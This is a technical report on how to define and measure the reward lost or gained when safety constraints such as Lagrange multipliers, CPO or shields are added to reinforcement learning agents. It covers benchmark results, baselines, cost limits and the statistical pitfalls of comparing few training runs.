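# Measuring the performance cost of safety constraints in reinforcement learning

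## Safety constraints, returns and training runs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of unsafe behaviour, such as time spent in a dangerous area, below a limit. A safety mechanism is anything engineers add to the agent's training or its choice of actions for that purpose. It may lower the reward the agent earns, leave it unchanged or raise it. The mechanism's performance cost is the reward earned without it minus the reward earned with it. Two agents trained in exactly the same way can earn quite different amounts, so an estimate based on a handful of agents may have the wrong size, or even the wrong sign.

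*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual account, in which an agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to a stopping point, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training adjusts the policy, usually by changing the weights of a neural network, to raise the expected return. This is the policy's average return over many episodes, since chance makes the return vary from one episode to the next.

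### The constrained problem

Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, where those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a second signal that counts unsafe behaviour. Write R for the return of an episode, C for the total of the second signal over the same episode (the constraint cost), and d for the highest expected constraint cost that counts as safe (the cost limit). The agent's problem is then to find the policy that will

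maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Every policy that meets a safety limit is also available to an agent without the limit, so the best return under the constraint can equal but never exceed the best return without it. This comparison assumes perfect optimisation. Real training stops short of the best policy, so a safety mechanism can improve the result, either by accident or by steering the search towards better policies.

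One example is the Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, a public suite of simulated robot tasks that Ji, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). A robot drives around a flat arena towards a goal. According to the task's documentation page, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the goal since the previous step, with a bonus on arrival. A new goal then appears at a random place. The first constrained level contains eight hazards, circular areas that the robot can drive through but should not, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A second signal, the cost, records violations. For the older Safety Gym version of the task, *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) defines the cost as 1 on every step that violates the constraint and 0 on every other step. Ji and colleagues set the cost limit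 at 25. Under that rule, the robot may violate the constraint on 25 of the 1,000 steps, or 2.5%.

The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a robot satisfies it exactly if it avoids the hazards in half its episodes and spends 50 steps inside them in each of the others. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the hazards represent. Kushwaha and colleagues list stricter alternatives, such as forbidding any violation at any step.

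Theorists usually discount both totals, multiplying the signal at step t by γ to the power t, with γ a little below 1, so that later steps count for less. Experimenters mostly report plain totals, which are not interchangeable with discounted ones. A robot that incurs a constraint cost of 0.25 per step on average has a plain total of 250 after 1,000 steps, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted total is about 25. It would meet a limit of 25 on the discounted total but exceed the same limit tenfold on the plain total. In this report, return and constraint cost mean the plain totals unless stated otherwise.

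### Safety mechanisms

The oldest method is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a weight λ before training and gives the agent r − λc at each step instead of the reward r, where c is the safety signal at that step. Because λ isn't derived from the safety limit, the agent may remain unsafe if the weight is too small, or avoid the goals as well as the hazards if it is too large. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, to test an agent that simply subtracts the safety signal from the reward. It stayed within the limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level and on two at the hardest.

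A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the training procedure adjusts as it goes. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the update rule:

new λ = max(old λ + η(C̄ − d), 0),

where C̄ is the agent's recent average constraint cost and η is a small step size. With d = 25, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, an average constraint cost of 45 raises λ to 0.7; if the average then falls to 15, λ drops back to 0.6. The multiplier works as a price on unsafe behaviour, and the price rises for as long as the agent exceeds the limit. OmniSafe warns that the method is sensitive to its settings: a large starting value or step size can leave the agent with a low return, and small ones can leave it in violation. The multiplier can also lag behind changes in the policy when estimates of the constraint cost arrive late, as *Structural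 Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

Trust-region methods restrict how far a single update may move the policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed the best-known of these methods, CPO. Each CPO update picks the policy with the best estimated return among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated constraint cost within d. The steps are small because the estimates come from data gathered with the current policy and are reliable only near it. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot the limit, so CPO is guaranteed only to nearly satisfy the constraint.

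In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) add to the agent's state the part of the safety limit that it has not yet used in the current episode. Once this safety budget drops below zero, a large penalty replaces the ordinary reward. The policy can therefore grow more cautious as the budget runs down. The aim is to respect the limit in every episode, not just on average. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, one implementation of the method met even the average limit on only three of the eight easiest tasks.

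A shield constrains the agent's actions directly. Alshiekh and colleagues compute it before training from a formal definition of safety and a simplified model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's choice only when it is unsafe. This protection applies from the first step of training, provided that someone can write a conservative model of the environment.

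### Seeds, runs and episodes

A training run is the complete training of one agent from scratch. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers. In a paper, "five seeds" normally means five training runs, each with a different seed. An evaluation episode is an episode that the agent plays after training, or during a pause in it, so that the experimenter can measure its behavior.

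Tomilin and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and averaged 128 evaluation episodes for each agent, so each method had 1,280 episodes but only ten training runs. The 128 episodes show accurately how good one agent is, but not how good the next agent trained with the same method would be. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to a single rat in a maze and the algorithm that produces agents to a subspecies of rat. Sending one rat through the maze 128 times is a poor way to learn about the subspecies. Since a claim about a safety mechanism is about the algorithm rather than one agent, experimenters have to repeat the training run to test it.

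Patterson and colleagues trace the variation between runs to two origins, the agent's initial state and the stream of data it then meets. In practice the randomness enters at several points:

- the starting weights of the neural network;
- the actions the agent samples from its policy while it explores;
- the environment, which in the Goal task places and turns the robot and the objects at random, and in other tasks adds noise to movement;
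- the order in which the training program draws stored experience for its updates.

Random differences between training runs can compound because the agent gathers its own data. If the robot happens to find a route to the goal early, the policy changes, which changes where the robot goes next and what it can learn there. The agent and the environment can also have separate random seeds. Code for Safety-Gymnasium sets the environment's seed when it resets the task, but that alone does not fix the network's starting weights.

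### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose an experimenter trains three agents, averages each one's return over many evaluation episodes, and gets 18, 22 and 26. The mean across runs is 22. The standard deviation measures how far individual runs lie from that mean. Here the squared deviations are 16, 0 and 16. Dividing their sum by one less than the number of runs gives 16, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 4. More runs would make this estimate more accurate but would not push it towards zero, because the trained agents differ from one another.

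The standard error measures how uncertain the mean is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4/√3 = 2.3. It shrinks as the number of runs grows.

Patterson and colleagues give the usual way to calculate a 95% confidence interval from the standard error, which is to multiply it by a number from Student's t distribution and extend the interval by that amount on each side of the mean. The multiplier is 4.303 for three runs, so the interval is 22 ± 9.9, or 12.1 to 31.9. With ten runs and the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error falls to 1.26 and the multiplier to 2.262, so the interval narrows to 19.1 to 24.9. The seven extra runs cut the width by a factor of about 3.5. Roughly half of that reduction comes from the multiplier, which is larger for three runs because three values give a poor estimate of the spread.

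The 95% means that if the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true mean. The method assumes that returns across runs roughly follow a bell curve, and a few failed runs can make this assumption false.

A paper could correctly report the returns of the same three agents as 22 ± 4 (standard deviation), 22 ± 2.3 (standard error) or 22 ± 9.9 (95% confidence interval), so readers need to know which quantity follows the ± sign to judge the result. Error bars of one standard error make the result look most precise, but with three runs and normally distributed returns, they contain the true mean only about 58% of the time. With intervals as wide as 22 ± 9.9, a 4-point drop in mean return caused by a safety mechanism would be very hard to tell from chance.

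### Two meanings of cost

Developers decide whether to adopt a safety mechanism partly by how much performance they expect to lose. Overestimating the loss can lead them to reject a mechanism that barely reduces performance, while underestimating it can lead them to adopt a mechanism and then loosen the limit when the agent performs worse than expected.

The vocabulary makes such estimates easy to misread. In papers on safe reinforcement learning, "cost" with no qualifier almost always means the safety signal, so a method with "low cost" is a safe one. In ordinary speech the cost of safety is what one gives up to get it. The two need separate names. Constraint cost is the total of the safety signal in an episode. Performance cost is

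mean return without the safety mechanism − mean return with it,

so that a positive figure is a loss and a negative figure a gain.

Results from Ji and colleagues show how the two can diverge. Their reference agent uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm that does not account for safety. PPO-Lag is PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The table converts their scores so that PPO's return on each task equals 1 and the cost limit is 25. In Ant Velocity, a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, and in Point Push, a simple robot must push a box to a goal.

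| Task and method | Return | Constraint cost | PPO's constraint cost | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity, PPO-Lag | 0.54 | 5.5 | 958 | 0.46 |
| Point Goal, PPO-Lag | 0.47 | 37.5 | 48 | 0.53 |
| Point Push, CPO | 2.22 | 20 | 58 | −1.22 |

On Ant Velocity, the multiplier reduced the return by nearly half and removed almost all of the unsafe behaviour. On Point Goal, it reduced the return by a slightly larger fraction but still left the agent over the limit. On Point Push, the CPO agent stayed within the limit and earned more than twice PPO's return, so the performance cost was negative. Some of that gain may come from the change of algorithm, because CPO differs from PPO in more than its constraint.

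## Defining the performance cost before measuring it

Two research groups have trained PPO-Lag on Point Goal with a cost limit of 25. Ji and colleagues, using Safety-Gymnasium, found that its reward was 53% lower than PPO's. Tomilin and colleagues, using CRAX, found that it was 6% lower (34.3 against 36.6). Both figures may be right, because the CRAX version of the task has a different arena and its agents train for 500 million steps. PPO-Lag also kept to the limit in CRAX but not in Safety-Gymnasium. The performance cost has no definite meaning until we specify which agents to compare, at which limit, at what point in training and in what units.

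An experiment's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. For the CRAX result, the estimand is the expected return of PPO minus that of PPO-Lag with a limit of 25. Both returns are for level 1 of Point Goal after 500 million training steps, averaged over all the agents that each method might produce, in raw reward units. The estimate is 2.3 at level 1 and 13.3 at level 2, with everything else unchanged.

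### The baseline

The cleanest baseline is the same algorithm with the safety mechanism switched off. If both versions are tuned equally, any difference in expected return comes from the mechanism. This baseline suits a researcher who wants to know what the mechanism does. An engineer deciding whether to adopt it may care more about a comparison with the best agent available without it, regardless of algorithm.

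The two baselines can give very different performance costs. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) compares methods that learn safe behaviour from human demonstrations. In one task, Point Circle, a robot earns reward by circling and should stay inside a boundary. VICRL, which trains its policy with PPO, earned 26.3. PPO alone, with matching settings, earned 32.6, so VICRL's performance cost against its own algorithm was 6.3, or 19%. The paper measures every method against soft actor-critic (SAC), a different training algorithm, which earned 58.8. Against SAC, VICRL's performance cost was 32.5, or 55%, but most of that is the gap between SAC and PPO, which is unrelated to safety.

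A team that would never deploy an unsafe agent has little use for either number, because its alternative is another safe agent. On level 1 of Point Goal in CRAX, a fixed penalty, the simplest safe option, gave a return of 27.1, and PPO-Lag's return was 7.2 higher. That difference is useful for comparing the two mechanisms, but it isn't a performance cost.

### The limit, the time and the units

The cost limit should depend on how much unsafe behaviour the people affected by the application can tolerate. Using the benchmarks' conventional limit of 25 makes results easier to compare with earlier work, but a small performance cost at that limit is not evidence that the performance cost would also be small at a limit of 5.

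Most experimenters compare final returns, which suits an agent that trains in simulation and is then deployed with a fixed policy. If the agent learns while deployed, every poor episode is a real loss, so the average return over training is the better measure. Suppose PPO's return rises steadily from 0 to 30 over the first half of training and then stays there, while the constrained agent's return rises steadily from 0 to 30 over the whole of training. The performance cost is zero when measured by final return, but 7.5 when measured by average return, because PPO averages 22.5 and the constrained agent averages 15.

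Tomilin and colleagues measure something close to this with reward efficiency, which is the area under the return curve divided by the length of training and by the best final return of any constrained method on that task. P3O had the highest average score on the easiest level, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lag. P3O is a variant of PPO whose penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit. It also broke the limit most during training on all but one of the tasks, so it learned faster partly by acting unsafely. The divisor excludes unconstrained PPO, so reward efficiency compares the constrained methods only with each other. Measuring the performance cost over training requires subtracting the constrained arm's average return from the unconstrained arm's.

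Raw reward units give the loss directly but are hard to compare across tasks. On Ant Button, where a four-legged robot has to press buttons, Ji and colleagues report a return of 38.7 for PPO and 3.6 for PPO-Lag, a loss of 35. On Humanoid Velocity in CRAX, the return was 5,376 for PPO and 2,443 for PPO-Lag, a loss of 2,934. The second loss is over eighty times as large in raw units but smaller as a share of PPO's return, at 55% compared with 91%.

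A percentage loss is meaningful only if the baseline return is well above zero and zero is a meaningful reference point. In Papadopoulos and Vouros's experiments on Car Push, where a simulated car pushes a box to a goal, the SAC baseline earned only 1.50 and VICRL earned −9.05, a loss of 703%. Even when the baseline is well above zero, the percentage depends on where the reward scale puts zero. If a mechanism lowers the return from 10 to 8, the loss is 20%, but adding a constant bonus of 90 to every episode reduces it to 2% without changing which policy is best. A safer scale sets a random policy at zero and the unconstrained agent at one, with both reference values fixed before the comparison. If the unconstrained agent hardly beats the random policy, this scale also fails, and raw units are the only sensible choice.

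### The price at the optimum and the measured price

J(d) is the best return that any policy can reach under the cost limit d, and J(∞) is the best return without a limit. The performance cost of the limit at the optimum is J(∞) − J(d), which can't be negative.

An experimenter sees learners, though, and learners fall short of the best policy. Call the gap between the best return and the one actually reached the shortfall. Then

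measured price = price at the optimum + shortfall with the mechanism − shortfall without it.

If the best returns are 100 without the limit and 90 with it, the price at the optimum is 10. Suppose that training reaches 60 without the mechanism and 75 with it. The shortfalls are 40 and 15, so the measured price is 10 + 15 − 40 = −15. The mechanism has raised the return although the limit has a real price. (An agent that breaks its limit can have a negative shortfall, which is one reason to check safety before comparing returns.)

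An agent trained without a safety mechanism can fall far short of the best unconstrained policy. On Car Push, the human demonstrator in Papadopoulos and Vouros earned a return of 7.46 with no constraint violations, while SAC earned 1.50 with a constraint cost of 245. A person steering by keyboard may see things that the car's sensors miss, but the comparison strongly suggests that SAC was far from the best unconstrained policy. Its return is therefore a poor guide to how much return an agent must give up to be safe on this task.

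Level 2 of Point Goal in CRAX gives a case among trained agents. Tomilin and colleagues found the following returns there, averaged over ten training runs:

| Method | Return | Constraint cost | Performance cost against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30.0 | 97.3 | |
| PPO-Lag | 16.7 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| P3O | 64.1 | 23.4 | −34.1 |
| FOCOPS | 73.3 | 24.6 | −43.3 |

An unconstrained agent could have adopted the policies that FOCOPS, a trust-region method, found, so PPO fell at least 43 short of the best achievable return. PPO-Lag lost return and ended far below the limit, so some of its performance cost came from being more cautious than the limit required. An experimenter who had tested only PPO-Lag would have concluded that safety substantially reduces return on this task, while one who had tested only FOCOPS would have concluded that safety increases it.

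### How a constraint can raise the return

A safety constraint can speed up learning by narrowing the search. Suppose an agent on a grid has five possible moves at each step, and the only route to the goal takes six particular moves. An agent that moves at random finds the route on average once in 15,625 (5^6) attempts. If a shield removes two unsafe moves at every step, and the route uses none of the removed moves, the agent finds it once in 729 (3^6) attempts, about 21 times as often. If the best route does need a removed move, the agent can never take it, and the best performance it can achieve is lower than it would be without the shield.

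Constraints can also hinder the search for a good policy during training. On the hardest level of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to step between hazard zones, Tomilin and colleagues found that agents trained under the limit from the start became too cautious and left much of the permitted constraint cost unused. Agents trained without the limit for the first half of their steps and with it for the second half made better use of the permitted cost. The same training schedule gave no improvement on Point Goal.

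A safety mechanism can also raise the return by making episodes longer. In many walking tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 1,000 steps and has a 1% chance of falling at each step. It lasts 100 steps on average and earns 100. If a mechanism slows the robot so that it earns only 0.8 per step but cuts the chance of a fall to 0.1%, the robot lasts about 632 steps on average and earns about 506. A perfect learner would have found the slower gait without help, but the mechanism gives a real learner information about the risk of falling that the reward signal provides only weakly.

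A similar effect may explain the results on Point Goal. Level 1 has only hazards that the robot can drive through, and no constrained method there beat PPO's return by more than 0.6. Level 2 adds eight solid obstacles that block the robot and add to its constraint cost, so learning to avoid them could also help it reach the goals sooner. This explanation is incomplete, because an implementation of Sauté RL earned 61.3 on level 2, twice PPO's return, with a constraint cost of 127, which was higher than PPO's.

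Safety mechanisms can also change training in ways that have little to do with safety. The small updates of trust-region methods, for example, can stabilize learning with or without a safety limit. PPO's clip range also restrains updates. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 in PPO-Lag on Point Push, the return rose from 25 to 81 with the limit unchanged. A safety mechanism that also tightens updates could produce a similar gain, and it would be wrong to credit that gain to the constraint. A third arm with the tighter updates but no limit would isolate the effect of the updates.

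### What an exact solver adds

Nobody knows J(d) for most robot tasks, so the shortfalls cannot be measured. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments based on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling a chemical plant or running a power grid. Most of its test cases are deterministic, so Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, can compute the best possible return with every constraint strictly enforced.

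In the unit commitment environment, the agent decides over 24 hours which of five generators to run and at what output. The return is the negative of the operating expense, so values closer to zero are better. The solver's optimum is −197,258. TRPO-Lag, a trust-region method with a Lagrange multiplier, reached −218,334 and FOCOPS reached −220,312, both with a constraint cost below the limit of 25. Their shortfalls are 21,076 and 23,054, or 11% and 12% of the optimum. P3O also stayed safe but reached only −556,101. A perfectly safe schedule exists at about a third of P3O's expense, but a reader without the solver's figure might have thought that safe operation required the higher expense.

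The solver's figure gives the shortfall of the constrained learner. Finding the performance cost at the optimum would also require running the solver without the safety constraints but with the same physics, and Ramanujam and colleagues don't report that result. Suppose this second solution came out at −180,000 and an unconstrained learner reached −200,000. The performance cost at the optimum would then be 17,258, and the unconstrained learner's shortfall would be 20,000. The measured performance cost of FOCOPS would be 17,258 + 23,054 − 20,000 = 20,312, which is close to the cost at the optimum only because the two shortfalls nearly cancel.

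Ramanujam and colleagues count an environment as solved to "reasonable optimality" if some algorithm comes within 35% of the best return with a constraint cost below 25. That tolerance is sensible for checking whether an algorithm works at all, but it is far too wide for measuring a performance cost of 5% or 10%, because either arm could fall short of its best possible return by more than that.

### The multiplier as a marginal price

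The Lagrange multiplier has an exact meaning at the optimum. Replace the limit with a charge of λ for each unit of constraint cost above d, and a credit for each unit below it. The agent then maximises

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d).

At the right value of λ, the maximum of this expression equals J(d), the best return under the limit. If d rises by a small amount and λ stays fixed, the same policy still maximizes the expression, and the maximum rises by λ for each unit added to d. To a first approximation, J(d) rises at the same rate, so λ is the return gained by loosening the limit by one unit or lost by tightening it by one. For example, if λ is 0.4 at a limit of 25, tightening the limit to 24 lowers the best return by about 0.4.

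For larger changes in the limit, tightening loses at least as much return as loosening by the same amount gains. Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether to play the best policy for a limit of 15 or the best for 35. The average constraint cost is then at most 25, and the average return is halfway between J(15) and J(35), so J(25) must be at least that high. With λ at 0.4, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 loses at least 4, and loosening it to 35 gains at most 4.

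In practice, the logged multiplier is rarely in units of return. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rescale the return and constraint-cost signals during training so that both affect the network's weights equally at λ = 1. This lets them compare settings across tasks, but a logged value of 0.4 no longer means 0.4 of return per unit of constraint cost. They use the slope of the curve that plots return against constraint cost to find how much return an additional unit of constraint cost is worth.

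### Sweeping the limit

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lag in CRAX with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the return by substantially more than loosening it to 35 raised it, as we would expect from the coin-toss argument. Extending a straight line from the results at 25 and 35 will therefore underestimate how much a stricter limit lowers the return.

Spoor and colleagues (revised March 2026) mapped the trade-off in much more detail. They trained agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using 25 fixed multipliers per task, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They also tested three ways of setting the multiplier at two cost limits per task. Each condition had ten training runs of 35 million steps, for a total of 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours. They averaged return and constraint cost over the last 5% of training.

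The curves differ in shape. On Point Circle, the return drops steeply once the constraint cost goes below about 20 and hardly changes above that, while on Point Button the slope is nearly constant. The multiplier that produces a given constraint cost also varies by task, so a value that suits one task can't be assumed to suit another. The profile is unreliable even on the same task. A multiplier picked from the Point Circle profile to give a constraint cost of 25 gave 4.75.

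The next table uses the PPO-Lag results of Spoor and colleagues at the two limits. The last column gives a rough marginal rate, the change in return divided by the change in the constraint cost that the agents actually reached.

| Task | Limits | Return at each limit | Constraint cost reached | Return per unit of constraint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 10 and 25 | 6.6 and 22.8 | 9.1 and 25.5 | 0.98 |
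| Point Circle | 10 and 25 | 42.4 and 41.8 | 9.6 and 19.9 | −0.06 |
| Hopper Velocity | 25 and 400 | 1,683 and 1,683 | 25 and 358 | 0.001 |
| Walker2d Velocity | 25 and 400 | 3,128 and 3,400 | 23 and 382 | 0.76 |
| Ant Velocity | 25 and 400 | 3,387 and 2,727 | 28 and 323 | −2.2 |

On Point Goal, with the same robot and baseline, an experimenter who chose a limit of 10 would report a performance cost about 16 points higher than one who chose 25. On Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot has to stay below a set speed, a limit 16 times looser did not improve performance.

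The negative slopes can't describe optimal policies, since a looser limit never lowers the best return. On Ant Velocity the standard deviation across runs was 23 at the tight limit and 1,055 at the loose one, so some agents trained under the loose limit must have done badly. The Hopper curve from the fixed multipliers also suggests imperfect learning, because it is steep below a constraint cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The coin-toss argument rules out that shape for perfect learners, since alternating between a policy from the flatter stretch and one from the steep stretch above it would beat the policies in between. Spoor and colleagues suspect that smoothing across highly variable runs causes some of the irregularities in their curves.

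They recommend testing each task at one limit where the curve is steep and another where it is flatter, such as 15 and 40 for Point Goal. The same advice applies to measuring performance costs, because one limit is not enough to tell whether a small loss comes from a good mechanism or an easy limit.

### Limits that do not bind

A constraint-cost limit of 25 doesn't constrain an agent that would have stayed below 25 anyway, so the multiplier for that limit is zero at the optimum. Tomilin and colleagues point out that PPO stays below the limit on two of their eight tasks at the easiest level. Its constraint cost was 20.2 in Humanoid Height, where a humanoid robot moves forward under an imaginary low ceiling, and 15.0 in Walker Pathway.

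The returns on these tasks nevertheless differ widely. On Humanoid Height, PPO earned 5,230 and PPO-Lag 2,793, a gap of 2,437, or 47%. The multiplier in this version of PPO-Lag starts at zero and rises only when the measured constraint cost exceeds the limit. The average constraint cost never exceeded the limit during training, so PPO-Lag should have trained almost exactly as PPO did. The gap therefore has to come from something other than the performance cost of safety, perhaps a difference in the code, a few unsafe batches early in individual runs, or chance. On Walker Pathway, PPO-Lag earned more than PPO, 8,974 compared with 8,262.

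Whether a limit binds also depends on the learner. SAC exceeded the limit on Humanoid Height, so the limit restricts SAC even though it does not restrict PPO. It may also restrict the best possible policy, in which case the performance cost at the optimum is positive even though PPO's is zero. Experimenters can detect a limit that doesn't bind by checking the constraint cost of the arm without the mechanism. If it is already below the limit, they should tighten the limit or drop the task from any estimate of the performance cost of safety.

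### Ratios and combined scores

It is tempting to fold return and safety into one number. Papadopoulos and Vouros propose a ratio, "the safety gained per unit of reward lost":

ρ = percentage reduction in constraint cost ÷ percentage reduction in return,

with both reductions measured against unconstrained SAC. Higher values are supposed to mean a more efficient mechanism. They treat a method as invalid if it raises the constraint cost, but they give no rule for a method that loses no return or gains some.

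ICRL, one of the methods tested on Car Push, cut the constraint cost by 27.1% and lowered the return by 23.3%, from 1.50 to 1.15. The ratio of these two reductions is 27.1/23.3 = 1.16. The next table keeps the same reduction in constraint cost and varies only the return.

| Return with the mechanism | Return lost | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 (reported) | 23.3% | 1.16 |
| 1.40 | 6.7% | 4.1 |
| 1.49 | 0.67% | 41 |
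| 1.50 | 0% | undefined |
| 1.51 | −0.67% | −41 |
| 3.00 | −100% | −0.27 |

Changing the return from 1.49 to 1.51 moves the ratio from 41 to −41. A difference that small is well within the noise, since ICRL's return had a standard deviation of 0.49 over three training runs, which gives a standard error of 0.28. Shifting ICRL's return by one standard error gives a ratio of 0.64 in one direction and about 6 in the other.

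The ratio also ranks methods in the wrong order when a method can increase return. On Car Push, the human demonstrator removed all of the constraint cost and earned nearly five times SAC's return, but has a ρ of −0.25. This ranks below VICRL, which scores 0.11 with a return of −9.05. Papadopoulos and Vouros also compute a pessimistic version, which makes each mean worse by one standard deviation before taking the ratio. This version penalises unstable methods, lowering ICRL's score from 1.16 to 0.23, but it still divides by a loss that may be close to zero.

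A weighted difference between return and constraint cost can be kept within fixed bounds. Ramanujam and colleagues rescale both quantities to run from 0 to 1 within each environment, then compute α times the return minus (1 − α) times the constraint cost, for 101 values of α between 0 and 1. The result always lies between −1 and 1. Trying many weights is better than hiding one arbitrary choice. The weakness is that the rescaling depends on the worst method in the comparison. In their grid storage environment, one algorithm had a constraint cost of 120,440. On a scale that runs up to that value, another algorithm's 2,122 becomes 0.018, which looks almost safe although it is 85 times the limit. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation can shrink large differences in violations this way.

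It is better to report the difference in return alongside each arm's constraint cost and the limit. The difference passes smoothly through zero when a loss becomes a gain, and readers can see whether the agent stayed within the limit. Anyone who needs to know how return trades off against safety can train the same method at two nearby limits and report the change in return per unit change in the limit.

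## How results from few runs have misled

Even a precisely defined performance cost can be badly wrong when estimated from a few training runs. The best-documented mistakes come from reinforcement learning without safety constraints, where researchers reported that one algorithm beat another and later work found a smaller difference, no clear difference, or the opposite. Estimates of performance cost are open to the same mistakes because they also depend on a comparison.

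### Ten identical runs that looked like two algorithms

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained ten agents with TRPO, a trust-region algorithm with no safety limit, on Half-Cheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot runs. The runs differed only in their random seeds. Islam and colleagues split them at random into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the spread inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, this p-value means that chance alone would produce so large a gap in fewer than two of every thousand experiments, even though the groups differed only by chance. The same procedure on Hopper gave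 p = 0.18, which most researchers would not count as a difference.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, report the same split with identical values of t and p. The two papers share three authors and should count as one piece of evidence. The values are also averages of tests along the whole training curve, so they are weak evidence about final returns. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some are bound to look lopsided. The experiment proves that a five-run comparison can produce a false difference, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

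In another result from Henderson and colleagues, five PPO runs on Half-Cheetah had a mean return of 2,201 with a standard error of 323. Suppose an experimenter compared PPO with an identical copy plus a safety mechanism that does nothing, using five runs for each. The difference between the two means would have a standard error of √2 × 323 = 457, or 21% of the mean return. Assuming roughly normal returns, the experimenter would find a performance cost above 21% about one time in six, and a gain above 21% equally often.

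Changing the seed alone can cause learning curves to differ widely. In *GzDRL* (2026), the learning curves of five PPO runs with the same seed coincided on a simulated hovering task. The curves of five runs with different seeds spread widely, although the environment's seed and every other setting stayed fixed. Five runs was the upper end of normal practice in 2017. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did all the papers they reviewed.

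### Failures that ten runs can miss

Returns are often far from normally distributed. Patterson and colleagues trained many agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns to predict the value of each action, on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. Most agents did well, but about 5% did very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these failures is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An experimenter who saw no failures would overestimate the average return and underestimate the spread, and so could not detect the problem from the data.

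Suppose a good run earns 100, a failed run earns −100, and 5% of runs fail in both arms. The true mean is 90 in each arm, so the performance cost is zero. With ten runs per arm, there is a 48% chance that one arm contains at least one failure and the other contains none. Each failure lowers its arm's mean by 20, so in these cases the estimated cost would be off by at least 20 in either direction.

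If the mechanism prevents the failures, its true performance cost is −10, which is a gain. But 60% of ten-run experiments would show no difference because no unconstrained run would fail. If the mechanism instead causes the failures, most experiments would miss a real loss of 10 because no constrained run would fail.

### One name, several programs

More runs do not help when the two agents being compared differ in something other than the safety mechanism. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on Half-Cheetah with the same network and settings. Over five runs each, the mean returns were 1,939, 834 and 205, with standard errors of 140, 317 and 256. The gap between the first implementation and the other two is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

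Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, looked for the cause of one such gap. Researchers had credited PPO's advantage over TRPO to its central idea, which is to clip each update so that the policy has less reason to change too much at once. Engstrom and colleagues found that the standard PPO program also contained nine details that the TRPO program lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and normalising the robot's observations. They trained both algorithms with and without such extras, using at least 80 agents for each average:

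| Task | PPO with extras | PPO without | TRPO with extras | TRPO without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 2,791 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1,030 | 586 |

PPO with extras is usually compared with plain TRPO. On Hopper, it leads plain TRPO by 470 but leads TRPO with the extras by only 47. On Humanoid, it leads plain TRPO by 220 but trails TRPO with the extras by 224, so the winner depends on whether TRPO has the extras, which many readers would not have noticed.

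The same thing can happen in a safety comparison. If an experimenter used standard PPO as the unconstrained arm and built the safe agent on plain TRPO, a safety mechanism with no effect on the return would have a measured performance cost of 470 on Hopper, or 19% of PPO's return. If the safe agent had the extras and the baseline were plain PPO, the same mechanism would appear to raise the return by 324. The error favours whichever arm has the better code, and using 80 runs per arm would make the estimate more precise without removing that error.

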